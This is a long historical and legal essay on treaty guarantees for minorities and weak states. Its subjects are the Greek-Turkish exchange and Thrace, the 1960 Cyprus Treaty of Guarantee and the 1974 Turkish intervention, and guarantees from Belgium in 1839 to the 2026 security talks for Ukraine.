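Reciprocity gave Germany a reason to honour the Upper Silesian convention in 1934, but it did much less to protect the minorities in Greece and Turkey. In 1964 Turkey used Istanbul's Greeks to pressure Greece over Cyprus, which gave Greek officials an excuse for the restrictions in Thrace.

A hostage restrains a government only if the government cares more about the hostage than about what it hopes to gain. Turkey evidently cared more about Cyprus than about land purchases by farmers in Thrace. Retaliation also fell on people who had no influence over the other government's decisions. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 45 made one country's duties conditional on the other's conduct. The better reading is that the duties were parallel, because the article gives neither country a right to suspend its duties.

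The Muslims' position in Greece improved even after few Greeks were left in Istanbul for Turkey to punish, which suggests that fear of retaliation was not their main protection. Greece had other reasons for restraint, since it had joined the European Community in 1981 and accepted individual complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in 1985. Turkey was also much stronger than Greece, which probably made Greek governments wary of expelling Turkey's kin. Occupation aside, Greece cared about Istanbul's Greeks but lacked the means to protect them.

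### Schools, muftis and the Halki seminary in 2026

In July 2026 Greece decided to close eight minority primary schools in Thrace because they had too few pupils, leaving 76. Halk TV's *Yunanistan Batı Trakya'daki Türk okullarını birer birer kapatıyor* reports that, according to minority representatives, there were 307 at the time of the Treaty of Lausanne. Turkey called the closures a breach of the treaty. Greek officials replied that ordinary schools face suspension with fewer than 15 pupils in a class, while minority schools operate with nine pupils and two teachers, according to the Bulgarian report *Затварят 8 турски училища в Тракия*.

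The dispute over the closure of Turkish minority schools in Greece repeats the argument over Albania's schools in 1935. Greece can say that it treats minority schools more generously than others. The minority can answer that a village child who loses the only bilingual school nearby loses more than a Greek child who moves to another Greek school. Mustafa Trampa, a leader of the minority, points out in Daily Sabah's *Greece's Turkish minority sounds alarm over school closures* that Turkey keeps Greek schools open in Istanbul and on Imbros with very few pupils.

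The two countries also disagree about who should choose the muftis, the minority's senior Muslim clerics. In October Greece appointed muftis in the towns of Komotini and Xanthi, although the community already had elected muftis there. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye slams Greece for violating Western Thrace minority rights* reports that Turkey and the minority rely on a 1913 treaty, a 1920 Greek law and the Treaty of Lausanne. Greece replies that Lausanne does not require elections, and that muftis also act as judges, so the state must appoint them.

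Greece has a reasonable case for appointing muftis who act as judges, but it could separate their judicial and religious roles. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated the religious freedom of İbrahim Şerif, the elected mufti of Komotini, by convicting him of usurping the office. Greece still does not recognise him as mufti.

The main Greek complaint concerns the Halki seminary, on an island near Istanbul, where the Patriarchate trained its clergy. It closed in 1971, after Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that private colleges had to belong to state universities and the Patriarchate refused to attach the seminary to one. In June 2026 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ordered officials to resume talks on reopening it. Al-Monitor's *Erdogan orders talks to reopen Orthodox Christian seminary in Turkey* (2026) reported the order shortly before a visit by Donald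 Trump, who had raised the matter with Erdoğan. The United States is not a party to the Treaty of Lausanne, nor was it a party to the Treaty of Berlin when it protested to Romania in 1902.

Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Erdoğan pushes new talks on reopening Halki Orthodox seminary* describes a plan for the Halki seminary to join Turkey's state-supervised system and admit students through the national entrance exam. The seminary was still closed at the end of November. Daily Sabah's *Greek president visits Istanbul seminary at heart of dispute* reports that Erdoğan had just told Greek President Tasoulas he wanted Greece to reciprocate Turkey's approach to minorities. The reopening may therefore have to wait for Greek concessions to Muslims in Thrace.

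### Whether the exchange was worth its cost

Defenders of the exchange can point out that Greece and Turkey have not gone to war with each other since 1922. They signed a treaty of friendship eight years after that war, and in 1934 the Greek statesman Eleftherios Venizelos nominated Atatürk for the Nobel Peace Prize. The convention also saved lives. Turkey was holding able-bodied Greek men whose families had already fled, many of them in labour battalions with high death rates, and Article 4 put these men first in line to leave. The Muslims of Greece might also have suffered badly if they had stayed among a million homeless and embittered refugees.

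The fate of those who stayed partly supports this argument. Istanbul's Greeks had a treaty, a League guarantee and a kin state, yet almost all eventually left, often after losing their property.

But most of the refugees had fled before the convention, so it did not separate them from their enemies. Greece's defeat had also ended its hopes of ruling Anatolia, which was reason enough for peace. And a government may still want territory after a minority has left it. Bulgaria occupied much of northern Greece in 1941, even though tens of thousands of Bulgarians had emigrated from Greece under the convention of 1919.

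The harm is more certain. The convention forced several hundred thousand people, most of whom had done nothing wrong, to leave their homes. Disease killed tens of thousands of refugees in Greece, mostly people who had fled before the convention was signed. By 1928 about one person in five in Greece was a refugee, and many lived in shanty towns for years. The exchange was perhaps defensible as a way to get people out of immediate danger, but it is much harder to justify making it compulsory for Muslims who wanted to stay, or barring refugees from ever returning.

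Later governments mostly remembered the exchange for the peace that followed. In 1937 a British royal commission under Lord Peel cited it as a precedent when proposing to partition Palestine, although the commission's plan could have moved some 225,000 Arabs and only about 1,250 Jews. In March 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt suggested moving the Germans out of East Prussia as the Greeks had been moved out of Turkey. The expulsions of Germans after 1945 involved about ten times as many people, and no treaty provided for another population to move the other way in exchange.

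## Cyprus and the Treaty of Guarantee of 1960

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, nearly 80 per cent of its people were Greek Cypriots and about 18 per cent were Turkish Cypriots. They lived in the same towns and often the same villages. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, and an underground army, EOKA, had fought the British for it since 1955. Most Turkish Cypriots preferred partition to Greek rule. In February 1959 Greece and Turkey agreed at Zürich on independence instead, and Britain and the Cypriot leaders accepted the terms in London a week later. Britain, Greece and Turkey became the guarantors. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus and cited its rights as a guarantor, whereas no power had ever used force to uphold the League's guarantee of minority rights.

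The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots built-in safeguards that minorities in Poland had lacked. The president was always a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots held three of the ten ministries, 15 of the 50 seats in parliament and 30 per cent of civil service posts. Tax laws needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members. Nobody could amend the Basic Articles, which contained the main terms of the settlement.

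### What the guarantors could do

The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) has four main articles. In Article I, Cyprus promised to maintain its independence, respect its constitution, and ban any activity promoting partition or union with another state. In Article II, the guarantors recognized and guaranteed the island's independence and the order set up by the Basic Articles, and promised to prohibit activity promoting partition or union as far as it concerned them. Article III protected the two military bases that Britain kept on the island as its own territory.

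Under Article IV, the guarantors had to respond to a breach by consulting each other about the "representations or measures" needed. If they could not act together, each kept the right to "take action" alone, but only to restore the state of affairs that the treaty had created.

A guarantor had a right to act alone but no duty to do so, and Turkish Cypriots could not demand help. The treaty also provided no court or neutral body to decide whether a breach had occurred, whether consultation had failed or whether a guarantor was really trying to restore the order established in 1960, so each guarantor would decide these questions for itself.

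### The breakdown of 1963–64 and Johnson's letter

By 1963 the two communities were deadlocked over taxes, local government and the army. In November the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the vetoes and separate majorities. He had reason to call the constitution unworkable, but his changes would have taken away the Turkish Cypriots' main protections. Turkey rejected them, and fighting began on 21 December. About 360 Turkish Cypriots and 170 Greek Cypriots died over the following months. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, nearly a quarter of the community, left their homes, many for armed enclaves. Turkish Cypriots also left the government. They say Greek Cypriots drove them out, while Greek Cypriots say the Turkish Cypriots withdrew voluntarily.

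At first the guarantors acted together, forming a truce force under British command within a week. In March 1964 the UN Security Council created a peacekeeping force to replace it. Turkey kept threatening to intervene, and *US President LB Johnson's Letter of 1964* mentions a note of 13 March that gave Makarios 36 hours to stop the violence.

In early June, with Turkey close to landing troops in Cyprus, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü. Their letters appear in *President Johnson and Prime Minister Inonu* (Johnson and Inonu, 1966). Johnson argued that the guarantors had not exhausted their consultations and that Turkey's real aim was a form of partition, which the treaty prohibited. He warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union became involved, and refused to let Turkey use American-supplied weapons for a landing. He also thought a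 landing could lead to the slaughter of tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots before Turkish troops could reach them.

İnönü replied that Turkey had consulted Britain and Greece for six months, while Greece encouraged the breaches it was supposed to prevent. He denied any plan for partition and insisted that Turkey had only postponed using its right. He also recalled that when Turkey first raised the crisis with Washington, in December, the Americans had said they were not a party to it.

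Turkey had a strong interest in the Turkish Cypriots and an army 65 kilometres away, but the United States had deterred it from invading. Turkey limited itself to air strikes on Greek Cypriot forces in August 1964, and most of the displaced stayed in the enclaves. In November 1967, after Greek Cypriot forces attacked two Turkish Cypriot villages, Turkey again threatened to invade. This time Greece withdrew several thousand troops it had stationed on the island beyond the 950 that a separate treaty allowed, but the constitution was not restored.

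### The coup and the two Turkish advances

Greece was a guarantor too, and in 1974 its military government broke the treaty. Makarios had demanded that it recall the Greek officers who commanded the Cypriot National Guard. On 15 July the Guard overthrew him and installed Nikos Sampson, a former EOKA gunman with a record of violence against Turkish Cypriots. Makarios escaped with British help.

Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later and asked Britain to intervene jointly with Turkey and let Turkish forces use its bases. Britain refused, and Ecevit would not join a conference with Greece. On 20 July Turkish troops landed near Kyrenia on the north coast. A ceasefire two days later left them with a narrow strip reaching towards Nicosia, the capital. On 23 July the Greek military government collapsed and Sampson resigned. Glafcos Clerides, the speaker of parliament,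 became acting president, as the constitution provided.

The guarantors then met in Geneva. On 30 July they noted that Cyprus had two autonomous administrations in practice, and called on Greek and Greek Cypriot forces to leave the Turkish enclaves they had occupied. At a second conference in August, Turkey demanded that about a third of the island come under Turkish Cypriot administration. Clerides asked for 36 to 48 hours to consult. Turkey refused, and on 14 August its army advanced again. Within three days it held about 36 per cent of Cyprus.

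Between 160,000 and 200,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes in the north, and about 50,000 Turkish Cypriots eventually moved there from the south. Most estimates put the Greek Cypriot dead and missing at more than 3,000. Turkey lost about 500 soldiers, and several hundred Turkish Cypriots also died. As the second advance began, Greek Cypriot gunmen killed about 200 Turkish Cypriots in four villages that Turkish troops had not reached. Johnson had warned of such killings in 1964, though he had feared far more deaths. Turkish soldiers killed Greek Cypriot civilians and raped women, as the European Commission of Human Rights found in 1976.

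### Why Britain did not use force

Historians usually start with the military difficulties. Kyle, in *British Policy on Cyprus 1974-2002*, thinks Britain's best chance came in the first hours after the coup, when it might have restored Makarios by relying on his popularity. But British forces would have faced Greek and Greek Cypriot troops, and memories of the war against EOKA made ministers fear another guerrilla campaign. Britain also had thousands of British families and tourists to protect. A joint operation with Turkey would have turned Greek Cypriots against the British bases.

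By August, Britain's likely opponent was Turkey. James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, wanted to deter a second Turkish advance and asked Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, to help plan for it. Kissinger refused and warned against further announcements of British military activity. Since the failed Suez expedition of 1956, Callaghan had believed that Britain should not fight in the Mediterranean without American support. Britain had raised its force from 3,000 to 5,500 men, but Lord Carver, the head of the armed forces, advised that fighting Turkey would take far more.

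A committee of MPs concluded in 1976 that Britain had had "a legal right, a moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene". The minister Roy Hattersley replied on the day of publication that intervention had been "neither right nor possible" (Hansard, 1976). The committee was too confident about August 1974, since a few thousand soldiers could hardly have stopped the Turkish army. Its case is better for the first day or two after the coup, although the success of an intervention would have depended on how Greek Cypriots reacted. The treaty gave Britain a legal right to act but did not oblige it to.

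In January 1975 Britain let Turkish Cypriot refugees on one of its bases leave for Turkey, from where they could go on to northern Cyprus. Callaghan argued that it would be inexcusable to use them as pawns. The committee thought his decision had contributed to partition, which Britain had promised in Article II to oppose.

### Did Turkey have the right?

Turkey argues that "action" in Article IV includes military action. Any state may already protest or cut off trade, so a special right to act alone would add little if it excluded force. Greek Cypriots answer that the drafters could have mentioned force and did not. Turkey has the stronger argument about the wording, especially since the treaty was meant to deter armed attempts at union or partition.

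The Charter of the United Nations is a bigger obstacle. Article 2(4) bans the use of force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and under Article 103 a member's duties under the Charter override its duties under other treaties. Turkey's defenders reply that Cyprus consented to intervention in advance, and that restoring its constitution would protect its independence. But an independent state can normally withdraw its consent to foreign troops, and Makarios's government had long rejected Turkey's claim to a right of armed intervention. Lawyers remain divided, though the Charter probably weakens the legal case for even a limited landing.

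The Security Council did not settle whether Article IV of the treaty allowed military intervention. In 1964 it cited Article 2(4) of the UN Charter but only noted the parties' positions on the treaties. On 20 July 1974, in Resolution 353, it demanded an end to foreign military intervention and asked for the withdrawal of foreign troops present "otherwise than under the authority of international agreements". Turkey could still claim that its troops had such authority. On 29 July, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly described the first Turkish landing as an exercise of Turkey's right under Article IV.

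The second advance is much harder to defend, because Sampson and the Greek military government had gone and a constitutional successor was in office. Turkey could fairly reply that the 1960 order had not worked since 1963, and that many Turkish Cypriots were still surrounded by hostile forces. But Article IV allowed action only to restore that order, and Turkey instead created a separate zone from which most Greek Cypriots had fled or would soon have to leave. In Resolution 360 of 16 August, the Security Council recorded its formal disapproval of the unilateral military action against Cyprus.

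In 1983 the Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state, the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus. Britain drafted Resolution 541, in which the Security Council called the declaration legally invalid. Only Turkey recognizes the state.

Individuals later took their claims to the European Court of Human Rights. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who owned land in Kyrenia, won her case against Turkey in 1996. The Court held Turkey responsible because its army had effective control of the north, and refused to accept the northern authorities' confiscation of her property. In a wider case brought by Cyprus, the Court found fourteen violations in 2001, including Turkey's failure to investigate the fate of missing Greek Cypriots. It awarded €90 million in 2014. President Nikos Christodoulides cites the Loizidou judgment as proof that illegality cannot create rights, according to Cyprus Mail's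 *Christodoulides* (2026). The judgment supports him on property, but the Court expressly declined to decide whether the 1974 intervention was lawful.

### Which community is weaker

Turkish Cypriots were the weaker party on the island. Greek Cypriots outnumbered them by more than four to one and controlled the government after 1963. Turkish Cypriots could not use their constitutional vetoes once they were outside the institutions, and UN troops could reduce the violence but not restore the constitution. Many Turkish Cypriots see the events of 1963–74 as the best argument for keeping a guarantor that is strong, nearby and willing to fight.

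Greek Cypriots are the weaker party in the region. They numbered about half a million in 1974, when Turkey had nearly 40 million people. Greece was hundreds of kilometres away and unable to stop the Turkish advance. Greek Cypriots cannot enforce any promise by Turkey to use its guarantee only for the permitted purpose. The treaty thus reduced the Turkish Cypriots' commitment problem by creating one for the Greek Cypriots.

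Turkey's protection has also had drawbacks for the Turkish Cypriots. They have been physically safer since 1974, but they have lived in an unrecognized state that depends on Turkey for money and defence. Settlers from Turkey have changed the population as well. One MP put their number at 35,000 as early as 1976, when only about 8,000 Greek Cypriots remained in the north.

### Guarantees in the talks of 2004 and 2017

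In 2004 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed a federation that would have kept the guarantee and extended it to the two federal states. About 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan, but 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots rejected it, many of them because Turkey would have kept troops on the island and claimed a right to intervene. Cyprus joined the European Union a week later, still divided.

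The guarantors took part in the next major attempt at a settlement, at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in 2017. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed ending the right of unilateral intervention and replacing the guarantee with international monitoring of the settlement. Greek Cypriots wanted all Turkish troops to leave, while Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots wanted some to stay, at least until a later review. Accounts differ on whether Turkey was prepared to give up its right to intervene, and there is no signed offer that would settle the question. The talks collapsed in July. Greek Cypriots blamed Turkey's position on troops and guarantees. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots blamed the Greek Cypriots and moved towards demanding two states, as Daily Sabah's *UN chief secures expanded talks prospect on future of divided Cyprus* recounts.

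### Where the negotiations stand in December 2026

The two communities' leaders are talking again but have not resumed formal negotiations. In December 2025, Christodoulides and the new Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, agreed to seek a solution with political equality, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN sees renewed opportunity for progress on Cyprus talks, says Guterres* (2026). Christodoulides wants to continue from where the talks stopped in 2017. Erhürman does not dispute the federal framework but first wants agreement on how to negotiate, as Philenews' *Τι χωρίζει Χριστοδουλίδη και Έρχιουρμαν πριν την άφιξη Γκουτέρες* explains. Turkey still prefers a two-state solution.

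The Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot sides remain far apart on the guarantee. Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides ties Turkey-EU progress to Cyprus settlement* (2026) reports that Christodoulides ruled out any middle ground on Turkey's role as guarantor in a June interview. In July the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, called Turkey's rights under the treaty indispensable and said that neither he nor Turkey would give them up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role*.

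Britain's position is in dispute too. After a drone struck its Akrotiri base in March, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Christodoulides began pressing for talks on the future of the bases, which he calls a "colonial remnant". Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026) reports that Britain has refused to consider giving up sovereignty over them. Article III obliges Cyprus, Greece and Turkey to respect the bases, so Britain has its own interest in the treaty.

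Guterres has invited both leaders to New York on 10 December, three weeks before he leaves office. Ta Nea's *Τριμερή για το Κυπριακό στη Νέα Υόρκη συγκαλεί ο Γκουτέρες* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on 9 November to open two new crossing points between north and south. Proto Thema's *Στις 10 Δεκεμβρίου η τριμερής Χριστοδουλίδη, Έρχιουρμαν και Γκουτέρες* reports that they had not reached a deal on the crossings when they met on 24 November, so any agreement may have been only in principle. Christodoulides hopes the meeting will lead to a larger conference with the guarantors. He expects Turkey to compromise only if it gains something from the European Union, such as easier visas or a better customs agreement.

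## Guarantees given to weak states, from Belgium to Ukraine

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In treaties signed in London on 19 April 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia made it an "independent and perpetually neutral State" and guaranteed the terms of its separation. Belgium had to stay out of other countries' wars. The arrangement suited the five powers because none wanted a rival to control the Belgian coast and fortresses.

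In some ways, a small state is easier to guarantee than a minority. It has its own army and diplomats, and an invasion is much harder to deny than discrimination in a school. But the treaties of 1839 did not specify what a guarantor had to do, who would decide whether a breach had occurred, or whether one power had to act if the others refused.

### Britain's extra treaties of 1870

When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, Bismarck gave *The Times* an old draft treaty under which France would have taken Belgium with Prussia's help. William Gladstone's British government decided not to rely on the 1839 guarantee alone, and in August it signed matching treaties with Prussia and France. If either army violated Belgium's neutrality, Britain would help the other defend Belgium, but would otherwise stay out of the war. The treaties would last until a year after the peace, when Belgium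 would again have only the 1839 guarantee. Parliament approved £2 million and 20,000 more soldiers.

The decisive battle, at Sedan, took place about ten kilometres from the Belgian border, and neither army crossed the border in force. Britain had made a specific threat, and whichever side invaded Belgium would have gained another enemy in the middle of a major war. But neither side's plans depended on marching through Belgium, so the threat did not have to outweigh a strong reason to invade.

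While arranging these treaties, Gladstone told the House of Commons that he could not accept that a guarantee bound every party to it, whatever position that party was in when the time came to act on it.

### Luxembourg's collective guarantee

Britain had already taken an even narrower view of its duty to Luxembourg. In 1867 the French emperor, Napoleon III, tried to buy the grand duchy from its ruler, the Dutch king. Prussia, which had a garrison in Luxembourg's fortress, objected. To prevent a war, a conference in London made Luxembourg neutral under the powers' "collective guarantee", and Prussia withdrew its troops.

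Within weeks the foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told Parliament that no guarantor could be called on to act alone. He called this "limited liability". France and Prussia, the states most likely to invade Luxembourg, were both guarantors, so on Stanley's reading an invasion by either would release all the others. Many in Prussia, which had demanded the guarantee in return for removing its garrison, were indignant. Stanley could reply that the treaty had prevented a war that spring and that Britain would not have signed a stronger one.

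German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914. When the French ambassador in London asked what Britain would do, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, referred him to the ministers' statements of 1867.

### August 1914

On the evening of 2 August Germany demanded free passage for its army through Belgium, claiming that France was about to invade. France had just promised Britain that it would respect Belgian neutrality. Belgium refused, German troops crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to his parliament that the invasion broke international law, but pleaded necessity.

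Germany had inherited Prussia's duties as a guarantor. Another guarantor, Austria-Hungary, declared war on Belgium later that month. The remaining three fought Germany.

The German war plan depended on going around the French border fortresses through Belgium, so Germany had a huge amount to gain by breaking the guarantee. Britain could send only about 100,000 men at first. German generals thought Britain would probably fight, but they expected to defeat France before British help made much difference. Britain was willing to act but too weak to deter Germany, like the small neighbour in the opening calculation.

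The invaders killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months and occupied almost the whole country for four years. Belgium recovered its independence in 1918 because the guarantors on its side won the war.

### Did Britain fight for the treaty?

Grey wanted to support France in any case, because a German victory would have left one power dominating the continent and the Channel coast. The British and French general staffs had been planning together since 1906. On 29 July 1914 the cabinet concluded that its response to an invasion of Belgium would be a matter of policy more than legal obligation.

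In 1908 Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, doubted that Britain would act if France violated Belgian neutrality, but thought it probably would if Germany did. In 1887, when the same treaty was in force but Britain was on better terms with Germany, a newspaper close to the government had argued that Britain could let German troops pass through Belgium.

Britain's interests made intervention likely, but the treaty helped it enter the war quickly and with a largely united government. At the end of July, most of the cabinet opposed going to war. Some ministers who would not fight for France or the balance of power were willing to fight for Belgium, especially once it chose to resist, and only two resigned. Without the invasion of Belgium, the government might have collapsed, and Britain would probably have joined the war later under a different one.

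### The guarantee promised at Munich

In the September 1938 agreement that gave Germany the Sudetenland, Britain and France stood by an earlier offer to join an international guarantee of Czechoslovakia's new borders against unprovoked aggression. Germany and Italy promised their own guarantee once Czechoslovakia had settled the claims of its Polish and Hungarian minorities. Poland took the border area of Teschen in October, and on 2 November Germany and Italy awarded Hungary a strip of southern Slovakia. Germany and Italy still gave no guarantee, although their condition had been met.

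Sir Thomas Inskip, the British minister for defence coordination, told Parliament on 4 October that Britain felt morally bound to treat the guarantee as already in force. In private, the government wanted a weaker commitment. At talks in Paris in November, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, proposed that the guarantee operate only if three of the four powers agreed. Germany and Italy were two of the four, so Britain and France could not have acted without German or Italian agreement. The French objected that this was less than they had promised in September.

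In February 1939 Britain and France asked Germany what it intended to do about guaranteeing Czechoslovakia. Germany replied that a guarantee was premature and that Western promises would encourage the Czechs to resist. Czechoslovakia had already handed over its border fortifications, and no British or French troops were near it.

On 13 March Hitler told the Slovak leader Jozef Tiso to declare independence or be left to Hungary. The Slovak parliament complied the next day. Overnight in Berlin, the Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha signed his country's submission under threat of an air attack on Prague, and German troops marched in.

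Neville Chamberlain told the Commons on 15 March that Slovakia's secession had ended the state whose borders Britain had proposed to guarantee, so Britain was no longer bound. No guarantee treaty existed, but Germany had brought about the secession itself, and a guarantee gives little protection if an invader can cancel it by first breaking up the protected state. Halifax told the French ambassador the same day that events had at least ended an embarrassing commitment.

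Chamberlain worded his promise to Poland on 31 March much more firmly. Britain would give all the support in its power if Poland's independence was clearly threatened and the Polish government considered it vital to fight. Britain and France declared war when Germany invaded in September, but they mounted no serious offensive in the west, and Poland fell within about five weeks. The promise had a clear trigger and willing guarantors, but Britain and France could not defend Poland in time.

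### What Ukraine received in Budapest

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. On 5 December 1994, as Ukraine joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States. They made six commitments to Ukraine:

1. To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
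2. Not to threaten or use force against its territory or independence, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows.
3. Not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests.
4. To seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used".
5. Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.
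6. To consult if questions arose about these commitments.

Most of these promises concern the signatories' own conduct. Britain and the United States promised only to consult if Russia broke its word and, in a case involving nuclear weapons, to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A guarantee, such as the League gave Poland's minorities, would have required more.

The American negotiators chose the English word "assurances" in the memorandum with Ukraine because they reserved "guarantee" for commitments like those to NATO allies, which could involve American troops. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that normally mean "guarantees", but the Americans made clear during the talks that they understood these words in the weaker sense of "assurances". After Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions breached the ban on economic pressure in a parallel memorandum,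 the United States denied that the memorandum was legally binding.

### Whether Ukraine gave up a working deterrent

Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads, but Moscow held the launch codes and controlled the command system. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have replaced these controls, since Ukraine had built some of the missiles. But the country had little money and no plant for making or renewing warheads, and it faced strong opposition from both Russia and the United States.

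Ukraine therefore gave up a possible future deterrent more than a working one. It received fuel for its nuclear power stations, debt relief and American aid. When the last warheads left in June 1996, Ukraine lost its main leverage over the other three signatories.

### The responses in 2014 and 2022

Russian troops seized Crimea in late February and March 2014, and Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. On 15 March Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent non-lethal equipment, but the United States did not approve the sale of anti-tank missiles until 2017.

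The United States and Britain did far more for Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 than they had in 2014. By January 2025 the United States had provided about $66 billion in military aid. Britain sent weapons and trained tens of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers. Neither sent troops to fight, largely because of the risk of war with a nuclear power. Ukraine's resistance and its supporters' interest in stopping Russia explain this help better than the Budapest Memorandum does, since its terms were the same in 2014 and did not require either country to send weapons.

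### Russia's justifications

After mass protests and the killing of about a hundred people, President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv in February 2014 and parliament removed him. Vladimir Putin argued on 4 March that if this was a revolution, a new state had arisen, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. But a state's agreements remain in force when its government changes, even unlawfully. In 2016 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov argued instead that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. This ignores the first two commitments in the Budapest Memorandum, which were to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to threaten or use force against it.

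Putin also claimed to be protecting Russian speakers. They had some cause for worry in February 2014, when parliament voted to repeal a law giving regional status to Russian, but the acting president did not sign the repeal. The UN human rights office reported that April that attacks on ethnic Russians were neither systematic nor widespread. Later laws cut back the use of Russian in schools and public life, and the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticized parts of them. Minorities once took similar grievances to the League. Such grievances could justify a complaint to an international body but not an invasion. In the 2022 invasion, Russian forces destroyed much of Mariupol, a largely Russian-speaking city.

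In 2022 Russia also claimed that Ukraine was committing genocide in the eastern Donbas region and that NATO's expansion threatened Russia. In March the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence of the alleged genocide and ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia did not comply. NATO had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member, and Russia could reasonably oppose this by diplomatic means. But when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian law ruled out joining any military alliance, and the Budapest Memorandum did not make respect for Ukraine's borders conditional on its neutrality.

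### Who would be bound by a new guarantee

The war continues in December 2026, and Ukraine wants firmer promises before it stops fighting. European plans centre on the Coalition of the Willing, a group of Ukraine's supporters led by France, Germany and Britain. Its *Paris Declaration* (2026), adopted on 6 January, offered legally binding guarantees that would include long-term military aid, a multinational force, and help if Russia attacked again. A European leaders' statement published by the Polish government had already proposed a peacetime Ukrainian army of 800,000.

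The American role is less certain. The draft declaration committed the United States to support the multinational force if it was attacked, but European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026) found that the final version dropped this commitment. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada mentions only "the proposed support of the US". The United States is not a formal party to the declaration.

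On 19 November Jared Kushner, one of President Donald Trump's negotiators, said in Berlin that Trump was open to giving Ukraine a guarantee like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ‘open’ to extending NATO mutual defence-type clause to Ukraine, says Kushner*. Kushner said the guarantee would have to be in America's interest.

NATO's Article 5 treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, but each ally decides what action to take. Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) points out that an arrangement merely "like" Article 5 does not establish who would respond or whether they would have to use force. NATO members also have shared commands and joint plans, and many host allied troops. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wants the terms of Ukraine's guarantee in writing now and wants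 them to last for decades, beyond Trump's term. Washington wants to put the terms in the final peace deal.

### What would trigger help

The guarantees would take effect only once a ceasefire began. The Paris Declaration provides for American-led monitoring and a special commission, including Coalition members, to decide who had broken the ceasefire and what should follow. This would improve on the Cyprus treaty, which left each guarantor to judge for itself. But the binding commitments had still to be finalized, and the Coalition's response to a new attack "may include" military force, intelligence, diplomacy or sanctions, so a government could impose a few sanctions and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

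Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, made a similar point on 30 November. According to UA.News' *Budanov Revealed Moscow's Response to Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, he said a promise that everyone would respond was meaningless unless it specified who would respond, how and with what. He also expected Russia to resist more strongly as the plans became more precise.

### Whether there would be foreign troops

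France, Britain and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent in January on deploying troops after the war. In the Coalition of the Willing's statement of 13 July, *Determined to accelerate progress to peace* (2026), the co-chairs said the multinational force was ready to operate on land, at sea and in the air, and would deploy at Ukraine's request once there was a credible end to hostilities. The Kyiv Independent reports that governments have yet to settle in law who would contribute, what the troops' mandate would be, and how they would respond to a violation.

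American negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases. Officials expect the monitoring to rely on drones, sensors and satellites, according to Geo News' *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine at summit of Kyiv's allies*. On 20 November Zelensky called for American bases in Ukraine and a duty on NATO countries to fight, the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026) reported. Troops on the ground would make a guarantor's promise more believable, because an attack that killed them would give their government a much larger stake in the conflict. For the same reason, governments want to be sure the fighting has stopped before sending them.

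### The objections from each side

Russia's public and private positions seem to differ. Kushner claimed that the Americans had made the Russians "comfortable" with a guarantee based on Article 5. UA.News reports that Putin accepted such a guarantee in private, on condition that Ukraine had no NATO bases or troops. But the day after Kushner spoke, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov rejected any "quasi-membership" of NATO, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Pushes Back Against U.S. Idea of NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). Russian officials have also called foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target".

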